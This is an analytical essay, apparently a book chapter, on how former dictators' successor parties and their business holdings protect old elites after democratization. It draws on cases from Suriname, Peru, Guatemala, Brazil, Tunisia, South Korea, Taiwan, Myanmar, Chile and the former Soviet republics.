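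### Open pride in Suriname and Peru

Loxton argues in *Why We Elect Former Dictators and Their Children* that former dictators who lead their parties, and their children who run for office, have little choice but to embrace the past. Dési Bouterse, Suriname's military ruler from 1980 to 1987, founded the National Democratic Party (NDP). After parliament elected him president in 2010, he made the anniversary of his coup a national holiday.

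Bouterse was then on trial for the killing of 15 opponents in December 1982. In 2012, his allies in parliament passed an amnesty that covered the murders, but military judges refused to apply it and resumed the trial. They convicted him in November 2019, while he was still president, and sentenced him to 20 years. He remained free during his appeals, although the NDP lost power in 2020. He went into hiding when his final appeal failed in December 2023, and was still in hiding when he died a year later, aged 79.

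Suriname's NDP helped delay the punishment of its founder, Desi Bouterse, for years, and he never went to prison. The party's electoral recovery came too late to help him further. It won the most seats in parliament in May 2025, five months after his death, and its leader, Jennifer Geerlings-Simons, became president that July.

Loyalty to a former ruler can conflict with winning votes, even within his family. Alberto Fujimori, Peru's autocratic president in the 1990s, was serving 25 years for human rights crimes when his daughter Keiko ran for president in 2016. To reassure voters, she promised not to use the office to benefit her family. In December 2017, her brother Kenji and nine other legislators from her party abstained in an impeachment vote, saving President Pedro Pablo Kuczynski from removal. Three days later, Kuczynski pardoned their father. The ten abstentions had done more for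 Fujimori than the party's official leadership had, although the courts annulled the pardon and restored it only several years later.

After Alberto Fujimori died in 2024, his daughter Keiko could praise him without voters worrying that she would free him. When she reached her fourth presidential runoff in 2026, her campaign website had a section on his "positive legacies", as Loxton noted in an interview with Gultasli (*Democratic Backsliding Is Driven More by Populism than Authoritarian Successor Parties*).

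### Ríos Montt's seat in Congress

Efraín Ríos Montt also embraced his record, and his party, the Guatemalan Republican Front, stayed loyal to him but lost support. It won 63 of 113 seats in Congress in 1999 and one of 158 in 2011. His term in Congress and the immunity it gave him ended in January 2012. Within two weeks, prosecutors had charged him with genocide against the Ixil Maya.

Efraín Ríos Montt was convicted in May 2013 and sentenced to 80 years in prison, but the Constitutional Court annulled the conviction ten days later. He died in 2018, aged 91, before a second trial had finished.

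Efraín Ríos Montt's seat in Congress had protected him, but losing it was only part of the reason he was prosecuted. He had also been out of Congress from 2004 to 2008, and no Guatemalan court tried him for genocide then. By 2012, the country had an attorney general, Claudia Paz y Paz, who was willing to bring the case. A former ruler without immunity can avoid trial while prosecutors are afraid to charge him, but he cannot know how long that will last.

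### When the old elite scatters

Members of an old regime can spread across several parties or run as independents instead of relying on one party. Loxton and Power call former officials who do this, before or after a transition to competitive elections, an "authoritarian diaspora". They expect officials to leave the ruling party when they would lose more by staying than by leaving. That is more likely if the regime performed badly or ended in a crisis, and if politicians have assets they can take with them, such as a famous name, a family fortune or a local following. Rules that make it easy to register new parties also encourage them to leave.

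Brazil is the clearest example. The first free legislative elections, held in 1986, gave seats to 219 people who had held office under the military regime, about 40 percent of the new Congress. They belonged to seven parties. About 15 percent were still in the PDS, 45 percent were in the PFL, and a third had joined the PMDB, the successor to the official opposition party under military rule. The two successor parties, the PDS and the PFL, therefore accounted for about 130 of the 219. Counting only the PDS would give about 33 and make the old elite seem to have almost disappeared. These politicians helped write the 1988 constitution, and by 1989 they had spread to 12 parties.

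Some parties that had split later allied again. The former PFL merged with another party in 2022 to form Brazil Union, which agreed in 2025 to an alliance with the Progressives, formerly the PDS.

Politicians from the old regime can protect their careers better by dispersing than by staying together in a successor party. Loxton and Power cite research by Buehler and Nataatmadja comparing Indonesia, where Golkar survived and kept most of the old elite, with the Philippines, where Marcos's party largely collapsed and its politicians dispersed. A larger share of former officials survived politically in the Philippines than in Indonesia. LeBas and Gray found that in Kenya, veterans of the former ruling party, KANU, had more electoral success than other politicians, although KANU had largely collapsed.

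These comparisons may exaggerate the benefit of leaving, because the politicians who defect are often those with the most money and strongest local support. They might have done just as well by staying. Officials without these advantages, including many career officers and party administrators, have less to offer a new party.

A diaspora makes it harder for the old elite to bargain as a group. Even if former officials held enough seats to block a constitutional amendment, those in seven parties would first have to agree among themselves, and their new leaders might order them to vote the other way. But if every large party contains veterans of the dictatorship, none may want to investigate the regime closely. Opponents also cannot remove the old elite's influence by defeating one party.

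In either case, the retired ruler depends on others' restraint. Kenya's Daniel arap Moi left office in 2002 after his party lost to a coalition led by Mwai Kibaki, his former vice president. Moi never stood trial and died in Nairobi in 2020. Ferdinand Marcos, by contrast, died in exile in Hawaii in 1989, while many of the local politicians who had supported him resumed their careers under new party labels.

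Loxton and Power doubt that the prospect of officials scattering to other parties would persuade a regime to give up power, because it is so uncertain. Although a local boss can privately judge that another party will take him, a ruler cannot get a promise from parties that his officials have not yet joined. Once they have joined, their careers no longer depend on him.

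## Judging the effect on the new democracy

A party that votes to block a former ruler's prosecution protects the ruler but denies the victims a trial. Whether the public benefits from a ruler leaving power with this protection depends on whether the party made the transition possible and how much it harmed the democracy that followed.

### Two separate questions

Researchers can study the harm to new democracies by comparing those where a successor party did well with those where it did badly. But this comparison leaves out the dictatorships whose rulers stayed in power, including any who would have left if they had had a party to rely on.

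Suppose that without successor parties, 20 of 100 dictatorships would become democracies, and 15 of the 20 (75 percent) would last. With successor parties, 40 would become democracies, but only 24 (60 percent) would last. A study of only the countries that became democracies would correctly show a survival rate 15 points lower with the parties, but it would not show that the parties had added nine lasting democracies. At a survival rate of 60 percent, the parties would increase the number of lasting democracies if they raised the number of transitions from 20 to more than 25.

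The parties might not be the cause of the lower survival rate. The 20 extra transitions took place in countries whose rulers would otherwise have stayed in power, and democracy may have been fragile there anyway. But 16 democracies fail with the parties and only five without them, and a failed democracy can leave a country worse off than before, as Myanmar's did.

In his book on transitions, Miller argues that democratization is easier when the ruling party is confident of doing well in elections, because it expects to give up less power. In his article on the same kind of party, he finds that its later success harms democracy. These findings are compatible because how easily a country democratizes is a separate question from how its democracy fares afterward.

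Some authoritarian successor parties played no part in persuading the old ruler to give up power. Noriega fell to an American invasion and Ben Ali to mass protests, so neither left because he trusted a party to protect him. Essebsi founded Nidaa Tounes the year after Ben Ali fled. Any good these parties did has to come from their effect on the new democracy.

### Giving the old elite a stake

After a transition, people who lost power may try to bring down the new system. The political scientist Juan Linz called such people a disloyal opposition, because they reject democracy itself as well as the government's policies. Loxton argues that a successor party can draw them into democratic politics by giving them a voice and a legal way back to office. An officer whose allies may win the next election has less reason to plot a coup. Slater and Wong make this argument about Taiwan, South Korea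 and Indonesia in a chapter of *Life after Dictatorship* (Loxton and Mainwaring 2018).

The incentive to accept democratic rules lasts only as long as the party has a reasonable chance of gaining office. Golkar's politicians could expect cabinet posts even after a poor result, whereas the USDP's defeats left Myanmar's commander with no legal way to become president.

Loxton adds a more speculative benefit, which is that rulers elsewhere may see that people like them have prospered under democracy and decide to risk it themselves. Slater and Wong suggested in 2013 that Myanmar's rulers might take hope from strong successor parties in neighbouring countries. The generals did allow a competitive election two years later, but their party lost badly twice, so their experience might now discourage other dictators.

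### Ziblatt on European conservatives

Daniel Ziblatt's chapter in the same book applies the argument to Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when countries were extending the vote to workers and farm labourers. The landowners and officials who had governed under the old rules had much to lose. Ziblatt compares their conservative parties to modern successor parties. He argues that where the conservative parties were strong, as in Britain and Sweden, the old elite felt less threatened and became "reluctant democrats". Where they were weak, as in Germany and Spain, the elite opposed democracy, and strong radical right parties were more likely to appear later.

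Britain's Conservatives had local associations and a popular social organization, the Primrose League. In 1884, their leader Lord Salisbury accepted a large expansion of the right to vote in return for new constituency boundaries that helped the party in the suburbs. The Conservatives then governed for most of the next 20 years. Prussia's conservatives relied more on landlords' power over rural voters and on a voting system that gave extra weight to the rich. After 1918 they had to compete without these advantages. The main conservative party won about 20 percent of the vote in December 1924 and 7 percent in 1930, and in January 1933 it joined Hitler's first cabinet.

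The comparison fits the theory, but Britain also had an older parliament and had not just lost a world war. Its long parliamentary tradition could have produced both a strong conservative party and a stable democracy. The British Conservatives also were not always loyal to the rules. Between 1912 and 1914, their leader Andrew Bonar Law supported Ulster unionists who were arming themselves to resist self-government for Ireland.

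Unlike most modern dictators, these elites also feared taxes, land reform and the loss of status more than a murder trial if they gave up power. Ziblatt's cases are therefore better evidence that a party can reconcile a social class to democracy than that it can reassure a ruler who could be prosecuted for his crimes.

### Tunisia and Egypt

Loxton compared Tunisia and Egypt in 2016. Both countries overthrew a dictator in early 2011. In Tunisia, Nidaa Tounes gave former officials a way to compete, and it won both the parliamentary and presidential elections of 2014. No equivalent party emerged in Egypt. Loxton argues that this made former officials and their allies disloyal to democracy and contributed to its breakdown, which ended with the army's coup of July 2013.

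Egypt's old elite did have voters. Ahmed Shafik, Hosni Mubarak's last prime minister, won 48 percent in the presidential runoff of June 2012. A lasting party might have turned that support into seats and given the old elite a reason to wait for the next election. But Egypt also had a powerful army with large business interests and a history of ruling, while Tunisia's army was small and had stayed out of politics. During Tunisia's own crisis in 2013, the trade union federation and three other civic organizations brokered a settlement. A comparison of only two countries can't show how much of the difference in outcomes was due to Nidaa Tounes.

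The party's later history weakens the contrast further. Nidaa Tounes won 86 of the 217 seats in 2014 and governed with its Islamist rival, Ennahda. Nidaa Tounes began to split within about a year, largely over the role of President Essebsi's son Hafedh, and so many of its deputies left that Ennahda became the largest group in parliament. Essebsi died in July 2019, and Nidaa Tounes won three seats in that October's election. Kais Saied, a law lecturer with no party, won the presidency the same month with 73 percent of the vote.

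On 25 July 2021, Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. He later dissolved it, and in 2022 he introduced a new constitution that gave the president far more power.

A defender of Loxton's argument could answer that Saied did not belong to the old elite, and that Nidaa Tounes had almost disappeared by the time he acted. The theory predicts that former officials will behave better while they have a party, and on the whole they did. Some became Saied's victims. Police arrested Abir Moussi in 2023. She had been a senior figure in Ben Ali's party, and the party she later led won 17 seats in 2019.

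Still, Nidaa Tounes is partly to blame for what happened. The 2014 constitution provided for a constitutional court, but the parliament elected that year never agreed on its judges. When Saied claimed emergency powers in 2021, there was still no constitutional court to rule on whether he could use them. The party had also pushed through a 2017 law giving amnesty to officials implicated in corruption under Ben Ali if they had not personally profited. Nidaa Tounes gave the old elite a stake in democracy for about five years but did little to make democracy harder to overthrow.

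### Steadier party systems

Successor parties may also help voters by making the party system more stable. Riedl, whom Loxton cites, found that strong successor parties in Africa gave their opponents an organization to copy and a reason to unite. Politicians were less likely to change sides because the parties saw each other as archrivals. In Chile and El Salvador, successor parties stabilized the right side of the party system. But some of the stability came from electoral rules that strong outgoing regimes left behind, which kept new competitors out.

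Self and Hicken (2020), in *Authoritarian Legacies and Democratic Party Building*, tested whether parties of all kinds were better organized where a successor party survived. They used an index from 0 to 1, based on expert ratings of five features:

- permanent national organizations
- local branches
- distinct platforms
- links to voters based on policy more than on favours
- unity in the legislature.

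For each country, they compared the average score over up to ten years before democratization with the score afterward. In their larger sample, with 89 observations, a score 0.4 higher under dictatorship was associated with a score about 0.1 higher in the first year of democracy, after they controlled for income and other differences. The relationship was weaker after five and ten years. The type of dictatorship (military, personalist or party-based) made no consistent difference.

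The presence of a successor party had no clear effect by itself. But among countries that had one, Self and Hicken found that those with former ruling parties had weaker party systems than those with reactive parties, and the gap was larger where parties had been well organized under the dictatorship. Countries with reactive parties also had stronger party systems than countries with no successor party, at least where parties had already been fairly well organized.

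Self and Hicken explain that a strong former ruling party can use its advantages to hold its rivals back, while a reactive party brings experienced politicians and a clear brand but must compete on more equal terms. They cite Paraguay's Colorado Party, which democratized from a position of strength and has used that strength to set rules in its own favour. Golkar was too weak to dominate in this way, and its rivals copied its organization. A later version of the study, *Reacting to Democratization* (Self and Hicken 2025), adds evidence that surviving ruling parties can undermine clean elections.

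The harm is less certain than this explanation suggests. When Self and Hicken compared former ruling parties with all other cases together, including countries with no successor party, they found no effect. Their results therefore support the claim that former ruling parties do less good than reactive ones, but not that a country would be better off without them. The two types also emerge in different circumstances, which the study's controls may not fully account for.

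How the party behaves may matter as much as when it was founded. Grzymała-Busse (2020), in *Consequences of Authoritarian Party Exit and Reinvention for Democratic Competition*, used data from post-communist Europe, Africa, Asia and Latin America. She found that party competition was healthier where the old ruling party had left office and then remade itself as a committed democratic competitor. A party that clings to office and keeps access to state resources is likely to stifle competition.

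Slater and Wong's advice to concede early has a drawback. A party that follows it successfully may stay in office throughout the transition, as the Kuomintang did. This gives the ruler the safest way out of authoritarian rule, but the public has to wait longer to find out whether the party will accept defeat.

### Blocked trials and protected privileges

Successor parties have often used their power to stop trials. In Panama, President Pérez Balladares of the PRD had campaigned against Noriega, but one of his first acts in 1994 was to pardon hundreds of former officials for crimes ranging from corruption to murder, according to Loxton. Mexico's PRI used its strength during the transition to prevent any serious reckoning with the abuses of its 71 years in power.

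The PRI may have been more willing to accept defeat in 2000 because it was confident it could protect its people, so Mexicans may have gained an easier transition in return for the trials that never took place. Panamanians, by contrast, gained no such benefit from the party's pardons, because foreign troops had already removed the regime.

Loxton cites O'Donnell and Schmitter, two leading scholars of democratic transitions, who advised new democracies to protect the military's vital interests. They also thought that some crimes were too terrible to leave unpunished, even when punishing them was enormously risky. Later research suggests that trials may also reduce future abuses at home and in neighbouring countries, so blocking a trial can harm people who were not victims of the old regime.

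The parties also defend undemocratic institutions. The UDI did so openly in Chile, and in Brazil the two successor parties, the PDS and the PFL, supported the military's special powers more than any other major party did.

Authoritarian rule can also survive locally. After Mexico's PRI lost the presidency in 2000, it still governed many states. In some, it kept using fraud, intimidation and public money to win elections, which helped it regain the presidency in 2012. National statistics on democratic survival would not show this harm, because Mexico as a whole remained a democracy.

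### When the former dictator comes back

The most serious danger is that the party will restore dictatorship. Loxton gives three examples. In each, a former dictator won a democratic election as the party's candidate and then undermined democracy:

- Joaquín Balaguer ruled the Dominican Republic from 1966 until he lost an election in 1978. Voters returned him in 1986, and he set up a regime that held elections on unfair terms.
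- Didier Ratsiraka ruled Madagascar from 1976 to 1993 and came back in 1997. He packed the election commission and the constitutional court with supporters, harassed opponents and used fraud.
- Daniel Ortega led Nicaragua's Sandinista government until 1990 and returned in 2007. His government filled the electoral council with allies and committed fraud. Before the 2021 election, it arrested seven people who had hoped to run against him.

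Loxton suggests that former dictators may simply tend to act like dictators, and that the parties themselves may not be the problem. His list of six former dictators who returned to the presidency through a successor party between 1986 and 2010 allows a rough test of this. Besides these three, the list includes Hugo Banzer in Bolivia, Pedro Pires in Cape Verde and Dési Bouterse in Suriname, whose countries all remained democracies.

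A leader's earlier brutality was a poor guide to how he would govern once elected. *"Recycled Dictators" and Elections in Latin America* describes how Banzer's dictatorship of the 1970s imprisoned tens of thousands of people and killed hundreds. But as an elected president he needed a coalition in Congress, and he resigned in 2001 because he had cancer.

Loxton also names four former dictators who returned to power without a successor party, one in Benin, two in Nigeria and one in São Tomé and Príncipe. None of them restored dictatorship, although Olusegun Obasanjo's supporters in Nigeria tried and failed to get him a third term. Three of the six who returned with a successor party ended democracy. This could mean that a former dictator is more dangerous with an old and loyal organization behind him. But if the three cases of democracy ending had been distributed at random among the ten leaders,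 there would still have been a one-in-six chance that all three leaders had a successor party.

Niger is a counterexample to Loxton's suggestion. Mamadou Tandja had been a minister under military rule but never the dictator, and he won the presidency in 1999 as the candidate of the regime's former party. In 2009, near the end of his second term, he dissolved parliament and the constitutional court and held a referendum to stay in power. Soldiers overthrew him the next year.

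The effect of electing a dictator's child is harder to judge. Former dictators or their children have won the top office in about a fifth of the democracies established since the mid-1970s, according to Loxton. When Ferdinand Marcos Jr. won in the Philippines in 2022, Loxton wrote that the danger depended partly on how much children take after their parents. South Korea's Park Geun-hye, also a dictator's child, lost office in 2017 through a constitutional impeachment.

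The three cases suggest a simple safeguard. An exit agreement could let the party compete but bar the outgoing ruler from ever running for president. Such a ban need not destroy the party, as the case of Ríos Montt's party in Guatemala shows, but it removes one thing an ambitious ruler may hope to gain from leaving.

### Miller's result on democratic survival

Loxton's list of 65 new democracies shows no obvious overall harm from successor parties. According to its dates, democracy had broken down at least once by 2010 in 10 of the 47 countries with a prominent successor party (21 percent) and in 5 of the 18 without one (28 percent). The list treats the Dominican Republic and Nicaragua as continuous democracies. Counting them as breakdowns raises the first figure to 12 of 47 (26 percent).

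This comparison is biased in the parties' favor. A party needs time to win the 10 percent that makes it prominent, so a democracy that collapses quickly may never be counted as having a prominent successor party. The type of dictatorship may also bias the comparison. *The road to durable democracy* (Yan 2022) argues that the type of dictatorship is related to how long the next democracy lasts, and that elites from dominant-party regimes inherit resources that can help their successor parties. If such regimes also leave behind more capable states, the parties will seem responsible for stability they did not create.

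Miller tried to isolate the effect of former ruling parties' success with an instrumental variable, as Albertus and Menaldo did for holdover constitutions. He found that the parties' success reduced the survival and quality of democracy.

The finding deserves weight because Miller took the selection problem seriously, but it is very hard to find a convincing instrument, meaning a variable that affects the party's success and has no other influence on democracy. The influences on party success that he identified show why. A record of good policy may help the party win, but it may also leave a richer country in which democracy is more likely to last, which would hide some of the party's harm. Rules that disadvantage new parties also help the old one, but they may damage democracy directly by shutting out challengers, which would exaggerate the harm.

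Miller studied parties that had ruled under a dictatorship, so his estimate doesn't cover reactive parties such as the UDI. It also concerns the effect of success, so a party that settles into opposition with a quarter of the seats might protect its founders without doing the damage he found. Someone designing an exit may therefore want a party that is strong enough to block hostile laws but too weak to govern alone. Electoral rules can encourage this outcome but not guarantee it.

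### South Korea's martial law in December 2024

South Korea had long looked like one of the successes. The military regime's Democratic Justice Party won the first free presidential election in 1987 and merged with two opposition parties in 1990. The merged party, after several name changes, is now the People Power Party. It has repeatedly lost power and accepted defeat. It also did not protect the former military rulers Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo from trial. Kim Young-sam, a former opposition leader who became president through the merged party, let prosecutors try them. A court convicted both in 1996, though they received pardons the next year.

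On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of the People Power Party declared martial law, the first since the dictatorship. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government. The decree banned political activity, and soldiers entered the Assembly building. Members climbed fences to get in, and within about three hours they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn.

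The party's behaviour was mixed. Its leader, Han Dong-hoon, immediately condemned the decree, and 18 of its 108 legislators voted for the motion to lift it, which needed 151 votes and would have passed without them. Impeachment needed 200 votes, and the opposition had only 192. On 7 December, almost all the party's legislators boycotted the impeachment vote, and the motion failed. A week later, at least 12 of them supported a second motion, which passed with 204 votes. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

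The party's origins probably don't explain the decree. Yoon was a career prosecutor who had held no office under the dictatorship and joined the party only in 2021. He had even helped imprison Park Geun-hye, the old ruler's daughter. A president from another party might have done the same in that deadlock.

The boycott is stronger evidence against the party, because most of its members chose to protect a president who had just sent troops into parliament. But parties without authoritarian roots also protect their own presidents. The case counts against the idea that decades of electoral success make a successor party safe for democracy. Even if Slater and Wong are right that such parties make old elites willing to follow democratic rules, the party later chose a candidate who was not willing to follow them.

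South Korea's democracy survived because legislators, judges and some reluctant soldiers could stop the president. Miller and two colleagues found more generally that democracies last longer with independent courts, civilian control of the armed forces and other limits on leaders. Opponents negotiating the rulers' exit could accept a successor party in return for such limits, which would also protect the old elite when it is out of office.

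### Populism as the larger threat

Loxton now thinks that successor parties are not the main danger to democracy. In his 2026 interview with Gultasli, he said that they can shield abusers and defend undemocratic constitutions but rarely push a country back into dictatorship. He saw a different pattern in Turkey, the United States and, until recently, Hungary and Brazil, where populist leaders promised to take power from the elites and return it to the people, then concentrated it in their own hands.

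His argument is about which kind of politician appears most often in today's troubled democracies. It does not show that electing a successor party is less risky than electing a populist. That would require counting the governments of each kind that left democracy intact. The categories also overlap. Loxton points out that some successor parties use populist messages, and that some populists, such as Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil, praise an old dictatorship without leading a party that came from it.

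The decline of a successor party can also help a populist take power. In Hungary, the Socialists' collapse in 2010 helped Viktor Orbán's Fidesz win two-thirds of the seats, enough to write a new constitution alone. In Tunisia, Saied won the presidency as Nidaa Tounes fell apart. A stronger successor party would not necessarily have made either country safer, since voters had good reasons to abandon both parties. But a democracy that relies on one such party to represent much of the electorate is vulnerable to populists when that party fails.

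## Companies and shareholdings as a substitute for a party

A successor party protects the old elite only while people vote for it, but companies don't depend on voters. A ruler who owns a mine or a bank when he leaves office may keep the income for life and pass it to his children. Parties and companies can both be successor vehicles, meaning lasting organizations through which people who gave up control keep some influence or income.

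### What wealth can and cannot protect

An owner can collect dividends, employ staff and hire lobbyists without holding office. He can give money to whichever party is in power, so he doesn't depend on any one party staying popular. He can also move part of his fortune abroad, out of the next government's reach.

Unlike a party, a fortune does not give a former ruler votes in parliament to pass an amnesty or block a constitutional amendment. Its owner also depends on courts and governments to respect his property. Marandici (2024), in *Oligarchs, Political Ties and Nomenklatura Capitalism*, gives the example of Boris Berezovsky, a Russian businessman who had great informal influence over Boris Yeltsin's government in the 1990s. When his influence declined under Vladimir Putin, Berezovsky entered parliament, hoping for immunity from prosecution, but he soon went into exile.

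In the earlier invented example, leaving without a party was worth 0 to the ruler, because he had a 60 percent chance of a quiet retirement, worth 40, and a 40 percent chance of a trial, worth −60. Suppose a secure fortune raises the value of a quiet retirement to 60 but doesn't help in prison. Leaving without a party is then worth 12, compared with 32 for leaving with one. The fortune may also give opponents a reason to prosecute, because a conviction would let them seize it. If this raised the chance of a trial to 50 percent, leaving without a party would be worth 0 again.

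Property can reduce what a ruler loses by leaving office only if it would keep its value under his opponents. Licences and monopolies that his opponents could cancel give him a reason to stay.

### The Kuomintang's companies

Taiwan's rulers had both a party and a fortune, because their party, the Kuomintang, owned companies. In 1971 it founded Central Investment to manage its business interests. The party was not a legal person, so twelve individuals held the shares on its behalf. The party paid for the shares with government bonds, NT$35 million at first and another NT$165 million in 1973. By 2016 the company had capital of NT$11 billion.

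The Taipei High Administrative Court's judgment *112年度訴更一字第71號* (2025) examines where the party got the original NT$200 million. Between 1953 and 1972, state subsidies made up 83 percent of its annual income on average, and members' dues only 4 percent. Its budgets still fell short by a total of NT$235 million over those years.

The companies mainly benefited Kuomintang politicians, whose campaigns they helped to fund. This funding may have made the party more confident of winning free elections and so more willing to hold them, but there is no direct evidence that its leaders would have refused reform without the companies. *Political Parties in Business* (2011), which covers Taiwan and Ethiopia, describes such businesses as part of a ruling party's effort to capture the main institutions of a weak market economy. On that account, the Kuomintang built the companies to hold power, even if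 they later had other uses.

The Kuomintang's seats in the legislature protected its companies for 16 years after it first lost the presidency. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) held the presidency from 2000 to 2008, but the Kuomintang and its allies controlled the legislature and blocked bills on party assets. In 2016 the DPP won the presidency and its first legislative majority, and within months it passed a law to recover those assets. CIPAS's *The Act Governing the Settlement of Ill-gotten Properties by Political Parties* (2016), the official English text, lists fair competition between parties and transitional justice among the law's aims.

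The law reversed the burden of proof. Authorities presume that any property a party acquired after 15 August 1945 and still holds is ill-gotten, unless it came from dues, donations, election subsidies or the interest on these. To keep any other property, the party has to prove that it acquired it legitimately. This was difficult for the Kuomintang because the records of its bond purchases no longer existed.

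The party argued that it had brought businesses from mainland China and earned at least NT$1.66 billion before founding Central Investment. It also said the company had grown through skilled management and borrowing from the public. The Taipei court answered that the party had spent its earlier income and that the later profits grew out of the unexplained NT$200 million. The party added that some of its subsidies had been payment for secret work in China. The court replied that money spent on agents' wages could not also have paid for the company.

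In November 2016, the committee enforcing the law ordered the party to hand over Central Investment and its spinoff, Hsinyutai, within 30 days (Taipei Times, 2016). The top administrative court rejected the party's legal challenge in January 2024. The two companies were worth an estimated NT$15.6 billion, or about US$498 million (Taipei Times, 2024). That was more than four-fifths of the party's total assets as reported in 2018, NT$18.9 billion (Taipei Times, 2018). The government can use the money for human rights education, long-term care and social welfare.

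Other cases continued in 2026. In July the Kuomintang won a lawsuit over NT$3.2 billion that the committee had demanded for land the party had already sold, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT wins legal battle over NT$3.2 billion party asset penalty* (2026). In October the top administrative court ruled that the China Youth Corps was a Kuomintang affiliate, so the corps could not recover NT$5.61 billion in frozen assets. The corps said it had been independent for decades, and the Kuomintang accused the judges of serving the DPP, according to Taipei Times' *China Youth Corps ruled a KMT-affiliated body* (2026).

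The public paid for these companies through the subsidies, and opposition parties had to compete against the Kuomintang's fortune, which it had built under dictatorship. The party later lost most of that fortune, but it did not collapse and has kept voters' support.

A second invented example shows how a party can raise the expected value of a fortune. Suppose a shareholding pays 10 a year for 20 years, for a total of 200. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that the government confiscates it before the payment, the expected total is about 122. If a friendly party's seats reduce that risk to 1 percent, the expected total rises to about 180.

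### MEHL and MEC in Myanmar

Myanmar's army has two large conglomerates, Myanmar Economic Holdings Limited (MEHL) and Myanmar Economic Corporation (MEC). United Nations investigators found in 2019 that the two owned 120 businesses and had ties to another 27 (Global Witness 2019). The businesses included banks, insurers, builders and drug makers. Progressive Voice, a human rights group, says the conglomerates' revenue far exceeded that of any civilian-owned company in the country.

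Elected governments usually control an army partly through its budget, and income from companies weakens that control. If parliament cuts the military budget from 100 to 80 but the army receives 30 from its companies, the army can still spend 110. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar concluded in *The economic interests of the Myanmar military* (2019) that revenue from outside the budget helped the army operate without civilian oversight.

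The money benefited both the army and its leaders. Current and former senior officers ran the conglomerates, as Human Rights Watch's *How Myanmar's Armed Forces Fund Atrocities* (2019) describes. The income probably made it easier for the officers to accept an elected government in 2016, because that government could not cut off their funding. However, they also had their constitutional veto and control of three ministries, and nobody can say how much the companies' income contributed to that decision.

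The same income made it easier for the army to take power back. The army would keep its companies whether or not it respected elections, so they gave it no reason to avoid a coup. In 2019, the UN investigators recommended isolating the army financially, partly to "undercut its obstruction of the reform process" (press release reproduced in Rohingya Khobor, *UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar exposes military business ties*, 2019). The United States, Britain and the European Union imposed sanctions on both conglomerates within three months of the 2021 coup, too late to deter it.

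The profits of a large part of the economy went to Myanmar's army instead of the public. Parliament could not restrain the army, which had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

### SQM and Chile's copper law

In Chile, one arrangement enriched a relative of the dictator and another paid the armed forces.

Pinochet's regime privatized the mining company SQM in the 1980s. Julio Ponce, who was then Pinochet's son-in-law and had run state companies for the regime, gained control of it. Critics say he paid far less than it was worth. SQM later became one of the world's largest producers of lithium, which battery makers need.

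Ponce's family still has its investment in the lithium miner SQM. In June 2025, aged 79, he left the holding companies and passed control to his daughter Francisca, Pinochet's granddaughter. Creamer Media's *Chilean business magnate Ponce exits firms with stakes in lithium miner SQM* puts the family group's stake at just over a fifth of the shares.

SQM also shows how a company can buy influence without a party of its own. In 2017 it agreed to pay about 30 million dollars to settle American charges over payments to Chilean politicians and people connected to them. The recipients came from both the right and the centre-left.

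As far as the evidence shows, the SQM stake was simply a means of enrichment. There is no sign that it helped persuade Pinochet to leave. Ponce gained control of the company before the 1988 plebiscite, when Pinochet was still trying to stay in power. The company also did not protect Pinochet from arrest and prosecution.

The state has recovered part of the income without taking the family's shares. It owns the land where SQM extracts lithium, and the company's lease was due to end in 2030, so SQM had good reason to accept a joint venture with Codelco, the state copper company. The state receives 70 percent of the project's operating margin until 2030 and will receive 85 percent from 2031, according to Argus Media.

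Pinochet's regime strengthened the 1958 copper law, which gave the armed forces 10 percent of Codelco's export sales, with a guaranteed minimum, as *Chile a step closer to scrapping copper sales funding for military* explains. Because the law set a share of sales instead of profits, Codelco had to pay even when it made a loss.

This copper income may have reassured officers who feared that an elected government would cut their budgets. The junta members who refused to keep Pinochet in power by force in 1988 could expect their services to keep receiving it. But the constitution also protected serving commanders from dismissal, and there is no direct evidence that the copper money affected the junta's decision.

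The law remained in force for almost three decades of democracy. President Michelle Bachelet backed a bill to repeal it in 2009, according to MercoPress' *Chilean Congress to repeal copper sales law funding Armed Forces* (2009), and President Sebastián Piñera's government introduced another in 2011. Congress finally abolished the law in July 2019, but phased out Codelco's payments over more than a decade. In *Chilean lawmakers abolish law requiring Codelco to finance military*, Sherwood (2019) reports that a new fund under closer congressional oversight would finance the armed forces.

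The copper law harmed the public in ways beyond the payments themselves. Mining Journal explains that it left Codelco less to reinvest while the company was planning $39 billion in projects over ten years. The law also made joint ventures abroad harder, because other governments did not want to help finance the Chilean military.

### Insider privatization after communism

Under communism, officials and managers controlled firms that they could not sell or leave to their children. Privatization let some of them become owners. Russia's reformers had wanted outside shareholders to own the firms, but by the summer of 1993 insiders (the firms' managers and workers) held a majority of the shares in two-thirds of the privatized and privatizing firms, according to *State Power, Institutional Change, and the Politics of Privatization in Russia*.

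Some scholars argue that communist officials foresaw the end of the regime and used their influence to get rich before it came. If so, private wealth may have made them less determined to defend the old system. Marandici doubts that they foresaw this, and asks why officials who expected the collapse did not try harder to prevent it. Hardliners did attempt a coup in 1991, but they opposed private business and were probably not preparing for careers in it. Going into business was also risky, because the Soviet state had executed currency traders in the 1960s and the reforms of the 1980s might not last.

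Marandici collected data on 218 of the richest people in the 15 former Soviet republics between 2012 and 2015. Of the 199 with a recorded political background, 38 (19 percent) had held high office under the Soviet regime. The average age of the whole group in 1991 was only 29.

Nineteen percent is a large share for a group that made up a tiny part of the Soviet population, though Marandici treats it as evidence against the idea that old officials took over the economy. The count also leaves out the directors of state factories, who were among the main winners from insider privatization, and it dates from two decades after the transition, when some early fortunes had disappeared. Earlier research that Marandici cites found that former officials made up about half of the economic elite in Russia and Poland and about a third in Hungary.

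The differences between countries are more informative about how rulers leave power. Former high officials made up 64 percent of the richest people in Turkmenistan, 37 percent in Azerbaijan and 31 percent in Kazakhstan, where authoritarian rule continued or soon returned. Marandici found none in Estonia or Lithuania, where communists gave up power in competitive elections. Latvia, at 33 percent, does not fit the pattern, and the sample in most small countries was only about ten people. Still, 81 percent of the rich former officials held public office or worked as politicians after 1991, so many seem to have become rich because they kept power rather than as compensation for giving it up.

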